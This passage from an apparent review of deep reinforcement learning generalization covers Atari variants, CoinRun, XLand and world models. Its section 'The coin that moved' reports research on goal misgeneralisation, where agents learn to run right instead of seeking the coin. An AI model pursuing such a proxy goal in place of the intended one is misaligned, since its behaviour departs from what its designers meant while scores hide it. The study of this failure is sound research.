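Fine-tuning worked better here than it had for Gamrian and Goldberg. After only 10 million steps on each variant, a twentieth of the original training, the basic agent usually beat both its zero-shot score and a new agent trained for the same number of steps. In denser Freeway traffic, its score rose from 0.4 to 23.6, while a new agent reached 5.9. Rusu and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each variant, which may be one reason their results differ from Gamrian and Goldberg's. They tried only two random seeds per setting and reported the best three agents from each search, so typical agents may do somewhat worse.

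### Why the agents failed

The size of a change to a person's eye is a poor predictor of how much it hurts the agent's performance. Breakthru changes what the ball does when it hits a brick, yet the agent coped well, probably because keeping the ball in play is enough to score there. The harsher penalty in Freeway did not hurt performance, perhaps because an agent that avoids cars seldom meets it. Performance fell most with lines behind the ball, a hidden wall, a wider cannon, extra vehicles, filled track and a player in a new place. All of these change the picture from the first moments of play. Some also make the game harder, but in most cases agents trained on the altered version learned to play it well.

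Unfamiliar input therefore explains a large share of the failures. The strongest evidence is Gamrian and Goldberg's translation, which restored the score by changing only the picture. The evidence from the other three experiments is less direct. In Amidar, for example, nobody translated the filled segments back into unfilled ones, and doing so would have hidden information that the player needs.

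Some of the remaining failures occur because the policy works only along the agent's usual path. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls the underlying problem policy confounding. An agent's habits determine what it sees next, so a cue can correlate with the right action only because the agent always behaves the same way. The Amidar agent that relied on the displayed score is a likely example. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from failure in a changed environment, because it can happen in the original game once something pushes the agent off its usual path. The gain from random opening moves in Amidar suggests that such habits hurt performance there. They can't explain why the lines in Breakout ruined play, since the agent could still have followed its old path exactly.

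Missing concepts and unfamiliar input can both explain the same failure. By the working definition, a concept of a ball has to guide behaviour when the ball's surroundings look different, so an agent that loses track of the ball when a few lines appear in the background does not have a robust one. The agent still knew how to return the ball but lacked a general way of recognising it.

The experiment most like Vicarious's raised-paddle test used a narrower paddle in Breakout. Rainbow-IQN scored about half as much as an agent trained with the narrower paddle. It may have done so without adjusting its play, since a ball that would have hit the middle of the old paddle also hits the new one. But the unfamiliar paddle did not disrupt its play the way the raised paddle apparently disrupted the network's play in 2017.

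## Simplified games, human players and the opponent in Pong

Deep reinforcement learning agents can fail even when a change makes the game easier. The best-known case is Pong, Atari's version of table tennis. The player and a computer opponent move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers record the player's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

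### The opponent as a cue

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came across the problem while building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour, instead of a picture. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers through proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, which chooses each action through a series of simple comparisons.

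In Pong, the tree chose a move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will usually keep it level with the ball too. The opponent's position may even be more reliable to follow than the ball's, because the ball flickers on the Atari's screen.

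Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents that learn from the screen do the same by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Agents with DQN's convolutional network fell to about random play, whether trained with PPO or with DQN's own method. Saliency maps of these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a player that watches the ball, so the maps could not show that the network might be using the opponent to locate the ball.

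The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the readable agent again. It still learned to play well, so a good player doesn't need to see the opponent.

A missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could disrupt a network much as the extra lines did in Breakout. Another variant avoids this by keeping every object visible. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent hits it back, so its vertical position no longer shows where the ball is while the ball approaches the agent. This should make the game slightly easier for the agent, because the opponent has less time to get into position.

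Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that PPO fell from 18 to −15 in this version and DQN from 19 to −15. Random play scores about −20.6. IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that collects training data from many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6. PPO can learn this version if it trains on it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that PPO agents trained against the motionless opponent averaged 18.1 against it, while those trained on ordinary Pong averaged −12.6.

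These results fit the shortcut explanation well, but only the decision tree shows the shortcut directly, and the evidence for the convolutional agents is indirect. In ordinary Pong, the ball rarely approaches the agent while the opponent is far above or below it, so the combination of positions is new even though each object looks normal. It would help to know whether the convolutional agents lined up their paddles with the motionless opponent or moved in some unrelated way.

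Nothing in training penalised following the opponent, so it was a reasonable thing to learn. But an agent with a concept of a ball, in the working sense, should still be able to return the ball when the opponent stops moving, and most of these agents could not.

### Why make a game easier?

The variants come from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It had 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 and more than 224 variations of 33 games a year later. Most are meant as simplifications, which Blüml and colleagues define as changes after which people score at least as well as before. When an agent does badly in a harder version, such as some of the variants that Farebrother and colleagues used, the extra difficulty may be the reason, but a simplification should rule that out.

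The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while the game is running. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the ten cars, and writing 0 into each turns all the cars black. Pong stores the opponent's height in two cells, numbers 21 and 50, but only writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game immediately overwrites cell 50. To stop the opponent, HackAtari keeps writing the old height back while the ball travels towards the agent.

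The 2025 study covers 17 games, with one to four variations of each. Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, three of its successors (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO and IMPALA, all after 200 million frames of training on the original games. They trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others. Each agent played each version 30 times, with unreliable controls. The scores are interquartile means, the averages of the middle half of the results.

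To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculate a performance change:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the agent's score in the original game, R is the score of random play there, and M′ and R′ are the same two scores in the altered game. For PPO in Pong, M − R is 18 + 20.62, or 38.62. With the motionless opponent, M′ − R′ is −15 + 20.62, or 5.62. The change is therefore −33 / 38.62, or about −85%. A change of −100% means that the agent has lost its whole lead over random play. For IMPALA, the change is only about −10%.

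### Recoloured paddles and shifted shields

The table gives the scores for Pong and Breakout. The last row shows the results of people, whom Blüml and colleagues tested on one variant of each game after brief practice.

| Player | Pong | Opponent stands still | Breakout | All bricks red | Paddle and ball recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
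| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | 8.4 | – | 10.3 |

Making all the bricks red did no clear harm to PPO, and its small gain could be due to chance. DQN also coped, although new brick colours had ruined its play in the experiments by Beylier and colleagues. Recolouring the paddle and ball did far more harm. PPO lost 99% of its lead over random play, and IMPALA lost 75%.

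"Recoloured" means something different to a network than to a person. PPO's input is in shades of grey, so a new colour matters only if it is lighter or darker than the old one. The usual conversion is

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

with each value between 0 and 255. The appendix to the study describes the new colour only as "red", and HackAtari's *Modified Atari Games*, the project's list of variants, names the available colours without giving exact shades. In the emulator, the ordinary paddle and ball are already a light red, with values of 200, 72 and 72, which comes out as a grey of 110. If the new red were darker, with values of 130, 20 and 0 for example, the grey would be 51. A ball only a few pixels across would then be less than half as bright against the black background. This could also explain why DQN coped with one change of brick colour and not with another,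 since the shades may have differed.

The recoloured ball may therefore have been harder to see for the networks than for people, who played in colour. But IMPALA still scored 76, which suggests that the ball remained visible, assuming that IMPALA's input was grey too. PPO's score of 4 thus suggests that the agent had no general way of recognising a ball, the same weakness that Gamrian and Goldberg found when they drew lines on the background.

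It isn't clear why IMPALA coped better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method helped, and conclude that an agent's design affects its robustness more than the choice of algorithm does. They write in the main text that PPO used DQN's network, but in the appendix they describe a network like IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the type of network can't explain why PPO did so much worse than IMPALA with the recoloured paddle and ball.

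The test closest to Vicarious's raised paddle is in Space Invaders, where Blüml and colleagues moved the player's shields sideways. A shift of one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and a shift of three pixels cut it to 475. PPO scored 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 after the one-pixel shift and 1,158 after the three-pixel shift. IMPALA also kept most of its score, dropping from 11,514 to 8,252 after the three-pixel shift. A change that people often don't notice can ruin a DQN agent's play, but other deep reinforcement learning agents can tolerate it.

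### How people did

Blüml and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online service that finds study participants, and assigned each of them one of 15 games. The participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. They earned £7, plus up to £3 depending on their scores. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded some who had stopped playing or had technical problems. This left 128, or only about eight or nine per game, although the main text also gives the total as 134.

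The next table covers the other 13 games. Each entry gives the score in the original game and then in the altered one.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist: two extra police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
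| Bowling: only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
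| River Raid: player can shoot only when necessary | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

Blüml and colleagues report that people's scores rose sharply on 11 of the 15 games and less sharply on two. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the extra police cars chase the player but each robbery is worth more, and considerably in Ms. Pac-Man. Fatigue may explain the loss in Ms. Pac-Man, or people may have learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. The researchers treat all 15 changes as simplifications, although these two do not meet their own definition. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the convolutional agents, lost more than half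 its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

### Is this a fair comparison?

Unlike the agents, the people had 15 minutes to learn from their mistakes in the altered game. They always played the altered version last, so some of their gains may have come from practice. Before playing, they read a description of the game and its goal. The example page for Freeway also described the change: "All cars are stopped."

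The performance-change formula also makes a small improvement look large if a player started near the level of random play. People went from −15.2 to −12.2 in Pong, a gain of about 55% by this formula, but they were still losing heavily. PPO scored −15 in the same version, so even after its collapse it played only slightly worse than the people. In the recoloured Breakout, IMPALA's 76 points were more than seven times the human average. The study shows that people kept the modest skill they had. Expert players would have had more skill to lose, but Blüml and colleagues deliberately did not recruit any.

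Some variants also removed the agents' main source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues, in their study of readable agents, found that agents instead learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points. When HackAtari removed the monkeys, agents had nothing to punch and had never learned to climb, whereas people had read that the aim was to reach the joey. In the 2024 HackAtari tests, PPO scored zero even when it trained on the version without monkeys from the start. Its failure after training on the original game is therefore weak evidence of whether it recognised ladders or monkeys. The main difficulty was finding a reward that random exploration seldom reaches. Seaquest without enemies is similar, since agents earn most of their points by shooting them.

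A game that is easier for people can also be very different from anything in an agent's training. In ordinary Freeway, a chicken that waits for a car to pass can always cross eventually. If an agent has learned to wait, a row of parked cars could keep it waiting for the whole game. This would explain PPO's fall from 31 to 8, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. IMPALA did slightly better with the cars stopped than moving. Boxing may involve a different problem. The player's boxer is normally white and the opponent's black, so turning the player red makes the two look more alike in greyscale. All six agents scored between 77 and 99 in the original game and below zero after the change.

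The agents did not fail every time. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. IMPALA's huge gain in Asterix is harder to interpret because the score from random play also rose, from 219 points to 2,063, which suggests that the objects were worth more. HackAtari describes this variant as "more difficult", so it is a poor example of a simplification. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents "systematically fail" on simplified tasks, but their scores support a weaker claim, that most of the agents lost most of their skill on most of the variants.

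### What people bring to a game

People starting an Atari game already know what a ladder is for and that a moving object stays the same object when its colour changes. In a 2018 study, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They masked visual cues in a simple game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks of colour, but kept its underlying structure. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 when some of these cues were masked. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (Jaiswal and Srivastava, 2024) builds on this study, among others.

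People also do much worse when a game no longer looks like the world they know. The HackAtari variants keep the cues that people rely on but often change the ones that agents rely on. The human results therefore can't show that people would have learned more robust concepts from Pong or Breakout alone.

Jaiswal and Srivastava gave an agent a little of this knowledge. Their program sorts objects into five categories: the player's own figure, things that stay still, moving things to touch, moving things to avoid, and the player's bullets. It then learns from these categories with a simple form of Q-learning. In their version of Space Invaders, it reached the maximum score and still reached it when they changed the objects' colours, sizes or images. When they scattered the enemies, its score dropped to 42% of the maximum. DQN scored 51% in the original game and about 30% in every altered version,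 close to the 27% for random play.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Blüml and colleagues found the same pattern in the object-centric agents they tested, which receive information about objects instead of the ordinary picture. Some received lists of objects, as Vicarious's Schema Network did, while others received simplified pictures with the background removed. One picture-based agent, which received only the objects' silhouettes, scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 with the paddle and ball recoloured. In River Raid, its score fell only from 7,958 to 7,850 when the colours changed, while ordinary PPO's fell from 16,186 to 368.

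This robustness comes from the input, because silhouettes contain no colour that the agent could learn to depend on. Another agent received pictures in which the remaining objects kept their appearance, and recolouring the paddle and ball cut its Breakout score from 216 to 99.

Object-centric agents had more trouble with changes to how the game plays. The silhouette agent scored 33 in ordinary Freeway but 0 when the cars stopped, and in Frostbite its score fell from 290 to 4 when the ice floes stood still. The agents with readable decision trees did better, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But an agent can know where the objects are without learning which ones matter. The tree that followed the opponent in Pong had the ball's exact position but hardly used it.

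The silhouette agent's score, however, fell only from 19 to 12 against the motionless opponent, and the score of the agent that kept the objects' appearance fell from 18 to 12. Both agents could see the opponent, so an agent does not necessarily depend on that cue when it is available. Both had trained on 40 million frames, a fifth as many as ordinary PPO, and it is unclear whether their scores fell less because of the simpler pictures or the shorter training.

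Most of these agents also relied on a program that reads the objects' positions from the console's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions, network versions of their agents still learned to play eight of nine games about as well. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes agents whose object detectors learn without labelled examples.

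### Learning what causes what

To avoid the Pong shortcut, an agent could learn that the ball's movement causes the opponent's and not the other way round. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, present a tool called COMET that tries to work out such rules automatically. It records a game's screens along with the contents of the console's memory, and then searches for short equations that connect them. It might find, for example, that

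ball height = s₁ − 14

where s₁ is the value in one memory cell. Next it looks for a rule that predicts how s₁ changes from one step to the next, such as

new s₁ = s₁ + s₂

It then looks for the rule that governs s₂, and continues until it has found a rule for every memory cell that appears in an equation. Finally, a language model labels the cells. Here it identified s₂ as the ball's vertical speed.

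COMET is a tool designed to separate causes from correlations. From a single game of Pong lasting about 8,000 steps, it correctly identified the cells for the positions of the ball and paddles. But it wrongly identified the cell for the ball's vertical speed as the one that sets the opponent's speed. The opponent actually compares its own height with the ball's and moves towards it. The two speeds nearly always match, a correlation that also misled the agents, and COMET selects the simpler equation.

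Dillies and colleagues propose letting COMET change the ball's speed in memory and check whether this directly changes the opponent's speed. HackAtari's motionless opponent similarly breaks a link that ordinary play never breaks. Dillies and colleagues had not yet built such experiments into COMET, and they did not train an agent with the extracted rules, so it is unknown whether the rules would help an agent play better. COMET also needs access to the game's memory, which a player watching the screen doesn't have.

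The Darmstadt group has since rewritten more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) so that researchers can change the rules directly, including features that memory edits cannot reach, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on the original versions of 15 games and tested it on altered ones without further training. Performance fell overall, and improvements were rare. The agents trained for only 10 million steps, and the experiment covered only one learning method. The researchers also did not try to match the original Atari games exactly, and they note that small programming differences are enough to stop an agent trained in one version from playing in the other.

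## Does training on many levels produce concepts?

Most of the agents in the experiments so far trained on a single version of a single game. Defenders of deep reinforcement learning can reply that such training never rewarded the network for separating "paddle" from "this bright strip at this height". Policies that act alike on every training screen earn the same reward, so the network's design, the training algorithm and chance determine which one the agent learns. On this view, the failures show that a network can learn to play ordinary Breakout without such concepts, but not whether deep reinforcement learning can produce them.

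Defenders who give this reply concede to Marcus that DQN probably had no robust concept of a paddle, and dispute only the wider conclusion about deep reinforcement learning. But they could answer every failure by asking for more varied training, so the reply needs a testable prediction. If experimenters vary some feature during training, the agent should cope with new values of that feature, and ideally with some kinds of change it never met in training.

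### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure this. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so experimenters can make as many as they like and reserve some for testing.

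Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Agents used either DQN's network design or IMPALA's deeper one. The table shows how often they reached the coin, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
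|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks played those levels almost perfectly but failed on a third of the new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, IMPALA's network did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The amount of training was the same, so the improvement came from the greater variety of levels.

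*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as the training ones. In the study's somewhat harder version of CoinRun, an agent that couldn't see the screen still earned about half the maximum reward, so a success rate of two-thirds on new levels is less impressive than it sounds.

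One Procgen experiment comes close to directly testing the argument from narrow training. The agents met the levels in a fixed order and started again from the first whenever they failed, much as an Atari agent replays the same game. They became competent at the early levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing" that applied to levels in general. In the other experiments, which used the same games and learning method, agents trained on varied levels did much better.

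Narrow training may explain only part of DQN's failures. DQN's network may also be too small to learn a general solution, even when the training levels are varied enough to require one. It stayed well behind IMPALA's network in CoinRun even with unlimited levels, and it almost completely failed to learn the Procgen games.

These tests are also easier in one respect than testing an agent on Breakout with a raised paddle. The same program generates the training and test levels, so a new level rearranges familiar parts, whereas the paddle is never raised in ordinary Breakout. Marcus's complaint that deep learning requires too much data also still applies to an agent that needs thousands of levels to learn what a person learns in a few.

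### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

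The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. The A3C agent that scored 0.60 with a raised paddle probably had a capability failure, since it could no longer return the ball reliably.

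The distinction matters because a single agent can learn one part of a game well and another part badly. The CoinRun agents avoided hazards in levels they had never seen, so whatever they had learned about hazards guided their behaviour in new places, as a concept in the working sense should. But they had not effectively linked the coin to the reward. We can't tell from their behaviour whether they failed to represent the coin at all or represented it without connecting it to any action.

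The score alone would not show any of this and could be mistaken for partial success. In a repetition of the experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small lead may reflect only that the trained agent survived longer. In a cleaner check reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the experimenters made the moved coin invisible. Their agent's average reward barely changed, so it had mostly been running into the coin by accident.

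Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agents had learned in place of the coin. PPO, like A3C, trains both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually is, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases the agent went through the wall and kept going right.

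The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different proxies for the coin. This is another reason not to infer from A3C's value estimates in Breakout that its policy aimed at the tunnel.

### When does it make sense to speak of a goal?

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal is already to describe it in a rich way, and Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether the description is justified. It compares two explanations of the agent's path. If the agent is pursuing some reward R, but we don't know which, the probability of the path is

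p(path) = Σ p(path | R) × p(R)

summed over all the rewards it might be pursuing. The other explanation uses the same sum over fixed rules for choosing actions, with no reward in view. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second.

They tried the test in a small grid where the goal could be any open square. When a policy walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. For a policy that got lost when it started from a new square, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get bigger, so in CoinRun the researchers relied on observing the agents. Even where the calculation is practical, the test shows only which description fits the behaviour better and can't show that the network represents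 the goal.

### How much variety is enough?

If the argument from narrow training is right, agents should learn to seek the coin when its position varies. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a stricter test, in which the test positions lay mostly outside the training range, as a raised paddle does in Breakout. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level, so a little variation in training was enough for them to generalize beyond that range. If Breakout works the same way, training with paddles at a few different heights might produce an agent that can play with the paddle at other heights.

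Results were less encouraging in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agents still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region in training helped, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The way the games are displayed may explain the difference. CoinRun keeps the character at the centre of the screen, so a coin halfway through a level can look much like one at the end. The maze stays still, so cheese in another corner appears in a part of the picture where it never appeared in training.

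Some failures in such tests aren't clearly mistakes. In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of the cases that counted. The training rewards were consistent with either colour or shape being what mattered, so a person given only those rewards would also have had to guess.

The moved-coin result partly supports both sides. Marcus could point out that agents trained on a huge variety of levels still hadn't learned what the game was about. His opponents could answer that the coin's position was one of the few things that never varied, and that varying it largely solved the problem. The second point is better supported, because the experimenters tested it. But the result also shows that "varied training" is too vague, since varying almost everything else didn't teach the agents to look for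 the coin. Designers would have to know in advance which features to vary.

### Millions of tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presents XLand, DeepMind's attempt to vary nearly everything at once. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world of floors, ramps, other players and movable objects in a few shapes and colours. The agent sees the world in the first person and receives a goal built from relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The agent earns a point at every step when the goal is met.

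According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps, 4,000 times as many as DQN did for Breakout.

The researchers kept 1,678 combinations of game and world out of training and tested agents on each with seven different sets of fellow players, for 11,746 test tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for a person, mostly because they required an unwilling opponent to do something. This test is easy to pass, since a single point is enough. A more demanding measure compares the agent's score with that of the best mixture of trained agents available. On this measure, the final agent's median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on 90% of the tasks.

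The agent also played hide and seek and capture the flag. Neither game was in its training, but parts of both were familiar because it had often been given the goal of seeing another player. A better example of going beyond training comes from a world with no ramp to the upper floor, a kind of world the level generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, then fixed the slab in place with a freezing device and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent had been looking for a way up or just moving things around, as it tended to do when nothing else worked.

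A network could hardly do all this if it had only learned responses to particular images. The agent could be asked to hold a purple sphere in one game and avoid it in the next, in a different room each time, so it had to recognise the sphere regardless of the reward attached to it. This is the best evidence here that deep reinforcement learning can produce concepts under the working definition, including relational ones such as "near".

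Two features of the training limit what we can conclude from it. Besides learning from reward, the network was trained to predict which of the relations in its goal currently held, and was corrected when it was wrong. This taught it "near" and "on" directly, which no Atari agent is given for "paddle". Varied tasks were also not enough by themselves. The system continually chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent and, early in training, added a reward to encourage exploration. Without these aids, the agent learned nothing useful.

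The agent's failures fit the argument from narrow training well. In one test, it fell into a chasm between it and its target and could not get out. None of its training worlds had contained an inescapable place. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lead a follower to a particular floor.

DeepMind's next system, AdA, could also learn during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an enlarged XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and rules that change from one task to the next. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to find them by experiment. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its weights stay fixed, but it remembers earlier attempts.

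AdA improved on new, hand-designed tasks about as quickly as trained human players did. This comparison with people is fairer than the one using altered Atari games, because both AdA and the people could learn during the test. But AdA's tasks all combine the same kinds of objects and rules, so its success doesn't show how it would cope with different kinds.

### Do learned world models transfer better?

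More recently, researchers have studied whether an agent transfers better if it learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. Vicarious's Schema Network was an early example, though its designers supplied the objects and the form of the rules. If a network learned on its own how balls bounce, an agent could use that network to plan in an unfamiliar layout.

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested the most favourable case, in which the rules stay the same and only the surroundings change. They trained two kinds of world model in one room of a simple four-room environment and measured how well these predicted the next step in the other rooms, without further training. Their measure is

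G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room)

so a G of 1 means that the error has grown tenfold. When the input gave the agent's position as coordinates, errors rose in the new rooms, especially far outside the range of the training room. When it gave distances to nearby obstacles instead, predictions held up much better. An input with both kinds of information fell in between.

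Relative positions had given the Schema Network the same advantage with the raised paddle. Mesbah and Wu caution that distances are an especially helpful input because they change little after a move to another place. A network given less convenient inputs has to find such a description itself, and the model in their study that learned its own representation did not do so reliably.

World models are also vulnerable to changes in appearance. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean scenes and tested them with new backgrounds, lighting, camera positions and other visual changes. The table gives some of the agents' average scores. The movement tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk, have a maximum score of 1,000.

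| Agent | World model | Pictures strongly altered in training | Movement tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | 635 | 64 |
| SRM | No | Yes | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | Yes | Yes | 778 | 132 |

A world model made little difference on the movement tasks, although DreamerV3 did better than DrQ-v2 with the robot arm. Park and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar picture distorts the model's description of the scene, and each later prediction builds on that error. VIGOR alters half of the pictures in each training batch and trains the model to make the same predictions for them as for the nearly unaltered versions. The two agents trained on strongly altered pictures did best, with or without a world model, which again suggests that transfer depends heavily on what varies in training.

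Even a model that represents objects well may not produce good behaviour. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, trained a model to divide pictures into objects without object labels. After training on seven combinations of shape and colour, it reconstructed and predicted scenes with two new combinations about as well as scenes with the original seven. DreamerV3, which doesn't divide scenes into objects, also handled the new combinations, so handling them didn't require that division.

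When the researchers trained a policy on their model, a robot arm learned to reach a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and performed worse than it did with DreamerV3. The model's description of an object changed as the arm came near, even before they touched, which may have interfered with the policy. The researchers tested the policy only on the ordinary cube, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would transfer to new objects. The arm's difficulty with the cube shows that accurate predictions about objects are not enough for a concept in the working sense, which must also guide what the agent does.

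### Why today's general models are a different case

All the agents in this section began with no knowledge of the world outside their games. Today's general models train on large amounts of text and images before reinforcement learning, including descriptions and pictures of walls, paddles and coins in many settings. These models could have learned what a wall is from that material rather than from the rewards of a single game, so DQN's failures are not evidence that they lack the concept. They might still play an altered Breakout badly, since a model can describe a paddle correctly and move it to the wrong place. Reinforcement learning could also teach them the wrong goal if two goals earn the same reward throughout training, as they did in CoinRun.

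## What can be read from inside trained networks

A game score can understate or overstate what an agent has learned. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent failed when lines appeared in the background, but it could still return the ball once a translator had removed them. Most of the Pong agents won easily, but probably by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Researchers can learn more by examining a network's activity, meaning the numbers its units produce for each picture.

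### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers fit to read one fact from this activity. To look for the paddle's position, they run an agent through thousands of frames and record the activity of one layer. The console's memory supplies the true position. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

predicted position = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

comes as close as possible to the truth, where h₁ to hₙ are the activities of the layer's units. The network itself stays the same. Finally, they test the formula on new frames.

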